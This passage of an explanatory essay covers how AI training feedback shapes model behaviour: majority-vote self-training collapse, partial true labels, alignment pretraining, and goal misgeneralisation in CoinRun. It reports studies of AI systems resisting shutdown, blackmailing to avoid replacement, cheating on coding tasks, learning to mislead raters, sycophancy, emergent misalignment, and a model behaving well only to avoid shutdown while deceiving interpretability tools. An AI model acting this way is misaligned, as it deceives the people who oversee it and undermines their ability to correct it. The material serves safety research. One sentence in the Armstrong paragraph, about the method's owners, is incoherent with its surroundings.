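With three answers per vote, the average push towards "yes" is p(1 − p)(2p − 1), where p is the probability of "yes". The pushes cancel for two problems with equal and opposite preferences. The next table shows what happens if a small shared bias then makes "yes" more likely on both:

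| Probabilities of "yes" | Push from each problem | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 and 0.40 | 0.048 and −0.048 | 0 |
| After the bias: 0.65 and 0.45 | 0.068 and −0.025 | 0.043 |
| 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.072 and −0.072 | 0 |
| After the bias: 0.92 and 0.12 | 0.062 and −0.080 | −0.018 |

When the learner is undecided, with a probability of answering "yes" between 0.21 and 0.79, a small bias towards "yes" produces a further push towards "yes", so the bias grows. When the learner is more confident than that, the net push goes the other way and the bias shrinks.

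The outcome depends on whether the learner becomes confident about each problem before the shared bias v takes over. Each uᵢ changes only when the learner trains on problem i, so with more problems the learner takes longer to become confident about each one. But v changes whenever the learner trains on any problem, so adding problems doesn't slow its growth. A larger training set therefore gives the shared bias more time to take over.

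Ding derives a critical number of problems above which the learner collapses to giving every problem the same answer. The number is roughly the logarithm of one over the initial bias, divided by the product of the squared coupling strength and a factor that measures how undecided the learner is at the start. Doubling the coupling strength cuts the critical number to about a quarter. Making the initial bias ten times smaller has less effect, because the formula uses its logarithm. In simulations with one choice of settings, the critical number was about 536. Accuracy stayed near 80% below it and fell to 50% above it, as the learner collapsed. Learners that started beyond the 0.79 border never collapsed.

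Ding also tested the idea on a small neural network that compared the sums of two groups of three digits. The network trained briefly on true answers, then on its own votes. A version designed to cancel any shared bias collapsed in none of 168 runs. When Ding put a strong shared bias parameter back, the network collapsed in 335 of 336 runs. This is good evidence that a shared direction can cause collapse.

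The numerical predictions did much worse. Ding's best method was right in 71% of cases about whether most runs would collapse, while always predicting collapse would have been right in 73%. For one confident network, the theory predicted almost no growth in the shared bias, but 17 of 42 runs collapsed. Ding did not test any pretrained language models, so developers can't yet use the formula to work out how many problems are safe. But a real language model can fail in the way the theory describes, as the one that answered "1" to everything did.

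Preventing the model from giving one answer to everything is not enough to keep it accurate. Ding added a reward for keeping the two answers balanced across problems, and the small network then gave both about equally often. But its accuracy still fell to chance, because it had learned an arbitrary rule that had little to do with the digits' sums.

### Adding some true answers

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, tested whether wrong votes cause collapse by comparing every majority answer with the true one and ignoring the problems where they differed. Training then remained stable, which shows that wrong votes do cause collapse. This is compatible with Wilson and colleagues' finding that wrong votes can be harmless as long as they don't push the model in the same direction. Ignoring wrong votes is not a practical remedy, however, because it requires the true answer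 to every problem.

Some methods use the votes to decide which problems to train on. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) reports that in one earlier study, filtering problems by how consistently the model answered them delayed collapse. But a model that answers "1" every time is perfectly consistent, so this kind of filter can't detect the worst failures.

A more reliable option is to buy a few true answers. Wang, Lu and colleagues allowed each method true answers for 20% of the problems and tested it on six sets of maths problems. The average scores for three sizes of Qwen3 model, measured in billions of parameters, were:

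| Training | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.9% | 14.7% | 25.4% |
| Votes only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| True answers for a random 20%, votes for the rest | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| True answers for a selected 20%, votes for some of the rest (CARE) | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| True answers for all | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Random labels made almost no difference, because the model still learned from wrong votes on many of the other problems. It did better when trained only on the problems with true answers. A small task signal can therefore be of little use if the model also keeps receiving misleading rewards.

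The researchers' own method, CARE, uses two small classifiers to avoid this. The first predicts which votes are right, and the model trains on those it rates most likely to be right. The second identifies the problems whose true answers would change the training most, and the researchers obtain those answers. The model does not train on the remaining problems. Both classifiers learn from the true answers obtained so far.

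Some labels are more useful than others. Suppose that four of eight solutions give "12", three give "15" and one gives "9", so the majority vote rewards "12". If the true answer is "15", a label reverses the training, because the model learns to prefer three solutions that it would otherwise have learned to avoid. If the true answer is "20", the label stops the model from learning "12" but gives it no better solution to imitate, because all eight are wrong. Wang, Lu and colleagues measure the change by comparing the rewards under the vote with those under the true answer, after adjusting each set to have the same average and spread. The change is about 5.3 when the true answer is "15" and 2.8 when it is "20".

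CARE closed about half to nine-tenths of the gap between using votes only and using all the true answers. On logic puzzles, the smallest model scored 3.6% with votes only, 6.4% with random labels and 21.0% with CARE, about the same as with all the true answers. However, the largest model had only 8 billion parameters, and the researchers tuned some settings by hand for each model.

### Checking answers from outside

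For some tasks, a program can provide the task signal, so nobody has to write out the answers. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe such rewards in *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models*. For example, a developer can run a model's code on tests or have a proof checker verify each step of a proof. These checks don't change as the model learns, so it can't earn more reward just by becoming more confident in a wrong answer.

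He and colleagues expect such methods to scale better than voting, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. They tested a version of this idea with Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. A player may need several attempts to find that 25 × 4 − 3 makes 97, but can check it quickly. The researchers had a model check its own solutions by following written instructions, and rewarded it for solutions it judged correct.

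This worked much better than rewarding confidence. The checks became less accurate at around step 200, apparently because the model was learning to exploit them, but their accuracy then recovered while the model's solutions kept improving. A model that already followed instructions well improved from just over 60% accuracy to more than 80%. The base model succeeded with only one of two sets of instructions, so the method depends on the model's ability to check solutions properly.

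Self-checking is also only partly external, because the rules of arithmetic are fixed but the model still judges whether a solution follows them. A calculator would be safer for Countdown, just as running code is safer than having the model judge whether it works. Even then, the reward covers only what the check tests, so a program can pass all its tests and still fail on inputs they leave out.

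## What text prediction teaches a language model, and what later feedback changes

A language model usually spends most of its training predicting text before it is rewarded for its answers. At that stage it has had no feedback on how an AI system should behave, but it has processed many descriptions of AI behaviour in news reports, research papers and science fiction. A prompt that begins "You are an AI assistant" looks like the start of another such description.

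Suppose 100 documents describe an AI that is about to be shut down, and the AI resists in 60 of them. A model that has learned to predict these documents well will give resistance a probability of 0.6, because that minimises its average loss. If developers add 900 documents in which the AI accepts the shutdown, the best probability falls to 60 in 1,000, or 0.06. Real networks don't just count documents, so researchers have to test whether changing the text changes behaviour in this way.

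### Training on text about good and bad AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model was trained on ordinary text, mostly from the web. Another was trained on the same text after the researchers filtered out nearly everything about AI, which removed about 9% of the text. For the other two, they added documents about AI systems in difficult situations, which made up about 1% of the training text. The AI systems behaved badly in one set of documents and well in the other. Language models wrote both sets, in forms such as news articles, lectures and film plots.

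The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions, each with a choice between two actions. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can either make it follow their developers' goals or secretly make it pursue the AI's own goals. The misaligned action always offers some advantage, such as more power or a way to avoid shutdown. The researchers averaged the results over eight versions of the prompt, half of which reversed the order of the answers.

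The added documents described situations like those in 2,671 of the questions, which came from articles and podcasts about AI safety. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents. The models chose the misaligned action this often:

| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
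| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the 45% for ordinary text is weak evidence that the web teaches models to misbehave, and the rise to 51% is also hard to distinguish from guessing. Another run gives clearer evidence of harm. The researchers added the documents about bad behaviour in a short final stage of text prediction, and that model chose the misaligned action 74% of the time on the article questions and 68% on the textbook questions.

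The fall to 9% is too large to explain by guessing, and the fall to 6% on the textbook questions shows that the model had not just memorised answers. But both sets of questions cover similar dangers, and the same language model wrote both sets. The researchers also added fiction about virtuous AI characters, which worked much less well. They suggest that the main documents may have done better because those documents closely resembled the test.

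Adding good examples also worked better than removing text about AI. Tice and colleagues note that the good examples often describe an AI that considers a harmful action and rejects it, whereas the filtered training data contained few examples of an AI facing such a choice.

### How much survives later training

All four models went through the same post-training. They learned from about two million example conversations, then from about 260,000 pairs of replies in which one reply was marked as better. The last column of the table shows the results when the models were prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless. The gap between the model with ordinary text and the one with good examples was now 25 percentage points, down from 36. Without that instruction, it was about 22 points. Most of the effect remained, but the comparison is rough because the researchers used different prompts before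 and after post-training.

The model trained on documents about bad behaviour did better after post-training than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target. But when the same documents were added only near the end of text prediction, the rate after post-training was still about 43%. The timing seems to matter, but nobody has a good explanation for why.

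The differences also lasted through further training on multiple-choice questions and Python code, which had nothing to do with safety. But because of the cost, the researchers trained only one model for each condition, so they could not measure how much the results would vary between training runs. Their error bars show only the variation between different versions of the prompt.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a partial replication from March 2026, using a model about the size of o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy of a pretrained model on 230,000 of the documents about good behaviour and another on 230,000 about bad behaviour, and left a third copy unchanged. They then trained all three with reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and other reasoning tasks, with no safety training.

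On the questions from the original experiment, the models ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller. On more realistic conversations, the effect mostly disappeared. The model with good examples did better than the one with bad examples in a test of whether it would blackmail someone to avoid being replaced, but worse on difficult questions about human well-being. Both did at least as well as the model with neither. When the models worked as agents, for example on coding tasks they could complete only by cheating, their average scores did not differ significantly.

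OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may have made the subject of alignment more salient to the model, however the AI in them behaved. The replication used less of this text than the original experiment and added it only after pretraining, so earlier or longer exposure might have had a larger effect. Still, the results give little reason to expect a model's choices in short written dilemmas to predict what it does when it has a task to complete.

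AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, written before either experiment, argues that later training matters much more than pretraining. It cites an Anthropic experiment in which documents describing Claude as a frequent cheat made a Claude model cheat more. Even simple training aimed at the model's behaviour removed most of the increase. The essay adds that Claude seems to share its developer's interest in animal rights, an interest absent from most text on the internet. One reader replied that a model may still fall back on characters from its pretraining in situations very unlike its later training. If so, the effects of pretraining would be hardest to see in ordinary tests.

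### Is choosing the text a form of feedback?

Tice and colleagues changed the model's behaviour without rating anything it did, but the training documents contained a lot of information about the task. The researchers started with specific dilemmas, decided which action was right, and produced thousands of documents in which an AI chose that action and gave its reasons. For the article questions, this is close to supervised learning with the answers written out as stories.

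The filtered model is a better example of learning without a task signal, although somebody had to decide which text to remove. Nobody gave it the right answer to any dilemma, and it still chose the misaligned action less often than the model trained on ordinary text.

Unlike feedback, neither method responds to what the model does. A person who rates replies can object to a mistake that nobody had foreseen, but a document written before training covers only mistakes that someone has already imagined, unless the model generalises from it. Choosing the text can therefore replace some feedback, mainly by changing which behaviour the model starts with, but developers would still need feedback to find out whether the result was what they wanted.

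### The coin at the end of the level

The main objection to the argument about missing feedback is that learners also generalise badly when they have plenty of it. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe cases in which a model receives correct feedback throughout training but then competently pursues the wrong goal. They call this goal misgeneralisation. In the new situation, three things must be true:

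1. The model is still capable of achieving the intended goal, perhaps after a little extra training.
2. Its behaviour does not fit that goal.
3. Its behaviour does fit some other goal.

"Goal" here describes behaviour and does not imply that the model wants anything. The definition excludes a model that breaks down, such as one of the researchers' agents, which got stuck when they turned its view of the world upside down.

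The best-known example comes from Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts on the left and has to dodge enemies and obstacles. The agent's only reward was 10 points for collecting a coin. It trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels, but the coin was always at the right-hand end.

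When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end of the level. It still avoided the obstacles, so it had kept its skills. The reward had been correct on every training level, but it could not separate "get the coin" from "go to the right". Bayes' rule shows why:

new odds of "coin" over "right" = old odds × P(rewards | "coin") / P(rewards | "right")

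Both goals predict the same rewards on every training level, so the fraction is 1 and the odds never change, even after a hundred thousand levels of perfect feedback. As with the four cards, the learner's biases must determine which goal it learns.

To test whether the agent was heading for the wall behind the coin, the researchers made the wall passable. The agent reached it 114 times and ran straight through every time. But the critic, a part of the network that predicts future reward and guides the agent's training, gave the highest value to positions just before the wall. Seeing a coin made no clear difference to its predictions. So two parts of the same network had learned different substitutes for the intended goal.

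Another of their experiments resembles the cards even more closely. An agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the yellow gem in 89% of 102 cases, although it had never been rewarded for choosing colour over shape.

An agent can also collect a coin by accident on its way to the right. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. It got the coin in 59.1% of them, but a simple program that always moved right got it in 55.5%. The agent's small advantage may have come from avoiding obstacles. In a separate replication, Shah and colleagues found that making the coin invisible hardly affected the agent's score.

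Language models can fail in a similar way without any reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked algebra problems, each with two unknown values that the model had to ask for before answering. When they gave it "6 + 2", it asked, "What's 6?" Every example was consistent with two rules, "ask for what you need" and "always ask something first".

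### What the coin does to the argument

These cases show that feedback does not guarantee the intended generalisation. Image models trained on labels also generalise in unintended ways when they rely on a copyright tag or a mark on an X-ray. But the experimenters designed many of the cases so that two goals would coincide, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that such examples do not show how often the problem occurs in practice.

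The fix in CoinRun also supports part of the original argument. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place on just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to pursue it. Shah and colleagues found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. The game, the reward and the network stayed the same, so the improvement came from the extra information.

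As with the teacher's remarks about the four cards, the risk therefore depends on which alternatives the feedback rules out, and the amount of feedback is a poor guide to it.

### Ratings that reward persuasion

Unlike CoinRun's reward, which was correct, human ratings can be wrong, so a model that learns from them may learn to please the raters instead of doing the task. Suppose raters approve 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. A model that is right half the time gets approval for 65% of its answers. If it learns to make its wrong answers more convincing, so that raters approve 65% of those, its overall approval rises to 77.5%. To get the same improvement by answering more questions correctly, it would have to raise its accuracy from 50% to 75%.

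Wen, Zhong and colleagues found this pattern in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to give replies that people are likely to rate highly. The researchers gave people a few minutes to judge each of a model's answers to reading questions and programming problems. After RLHF, the model was better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. People accepted its wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems. Judges with more time might have caught more errors, but companies that collect ratings on a large scale also have limited time for each one.

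Sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, may have a similar cause. AI Futures Project attributes it mostly to what developers rewarded in later training, and less to the text models first learned from. Without those rewards, a model might still make mistakes, as the theorem about error-free training text shows, but its training would do less to make them persuasive.

Training on a narrow set of bad examples can also change a model's behaviour far beyond their subject. In 2025 Owain Evans and colleagues reported that language models trained to write code with hidden security flaws became deceptive and gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects, a result known as emergent misalignment. In an interview with Qureshi (2026), Evans suggests that training changes the character the model is playing. A generally malicious assistant is a more common character in the pretraining text than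 one who is malicious only about code, so it may be easier to learn. Evans says this is not a full explanation. Adding good examples may also hide the problem instead of solving it. When the researchers mixed poisonous seafood recipes with normal recipes for other dishes, the model seemed well behaved until a question mentioned the sea. Tice and colleagues found that their documents about well-behaved AI did not prevent emergent misalignment either. All four of their main models became broadly misaligned after training on bad medical, financial or sporting advice.

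### Three causes, three remedies

Unwanted generalisation can therefore come from missing feedback, wrong feedback, or correct feedback that covers too few cases and so leaves several goals possible. Shah and colleagues distinguish between the last two.

| Cause | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| No task signal | A model predicts text about AI, and nobody rates its behaviour | Information about the intended task |
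| A wrong signal | Raters approve convincing errors | More accurate judgements |
| A correct signal that covers too few cases | The coin is always at the right-hand end | Cases in which the possible goals disagree |

When there is feedback, developers can often tell whether it is wrong or incomplete by checking how it would score the unwanted behaviour. In CoinRun, running past the coin earns nothing, so the reward was correct and the problem was the training levels. A convincing wrong answer gets a high rating, so in that case the ratings are wrong.

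This test is harder to apply when nobody knows how the raters would have responded. InstructGPT, an early language model trained on human ratings, gave detailed advice on shoplifting. Shah and colleagues suggest its training may have included few harmful requests, so it learned to be informative whatever the question. But its developers had told the raters to put helpfulness first during training, so the raters might have approved of the advice. More examples of harmful requests would help if the first explanation is right, but if the second is right they would make the problem worse unless the raters first got better instructions.

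When a signal is missing, the designer needs to supply some information about what they want, through labels, a careful choice of data or a learner with suitable biases. More of the same unlabelled data may not help, as with the rotated factors.

When the feedback itself is wrong, answers need to be judged or checked more accurately. Raters could have more time, or a program could test the answers. AI systems could also debate one another, as in Google DeepMind's safety plan. Collecting ratings on more subjects from the same people would not be enough, because they might accept convincing errors on every subject.

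When the signal is correct but covers too few cases, developers need examples in which the possible goals call for different actions. This was easy in CoinRun because the researchers knew that the coin was always at the end of the level during training. In real life, many things stay the same throughout training without anyone noticing. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to arrange a user's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic. It might have learned to book restaurants, when the user wanted to meet friends wherever suited them. Its developers would not have thought to include examples from a pandemic in its training.

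Developers could instead have the system keep several possible goals in mind and ask a person to choose when those goals conflict. Armstrong and colleagues tested a version of this in CoinRun. Most of them did not work for the company that owns the method. Their system compared the new levels with the old ones and produced two candidate goals, which corresponded to getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end of the level. A person looked at one picture for each goal and chose the coin. After further training, the agent got the coin in 71.7% of levels. Without the person's choice, it pursued both goals and got the coin in 65.4%.

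One answer from a person was therefore more useful for deciding between these goals than the original 100,000 levels. But the method is proprietary, and the question helped only because the intended goal was one of the two candidates. Shah and colleagues point out that a system with many candidates could also ask for help too often to be of much use.

Different goals might produce the same behaviour throughout training. A capable model with an unwanted goal could behave well because it expected its developers to shut it down otherwise. It would earn the same rewards as a model with the intended goal, even if the ratings were accurate and the training cases varied. Shah and colleagues therefore also recommend examining how a model arrives at its answers, though they warn that a model might learn to deceive the tools used for this too.
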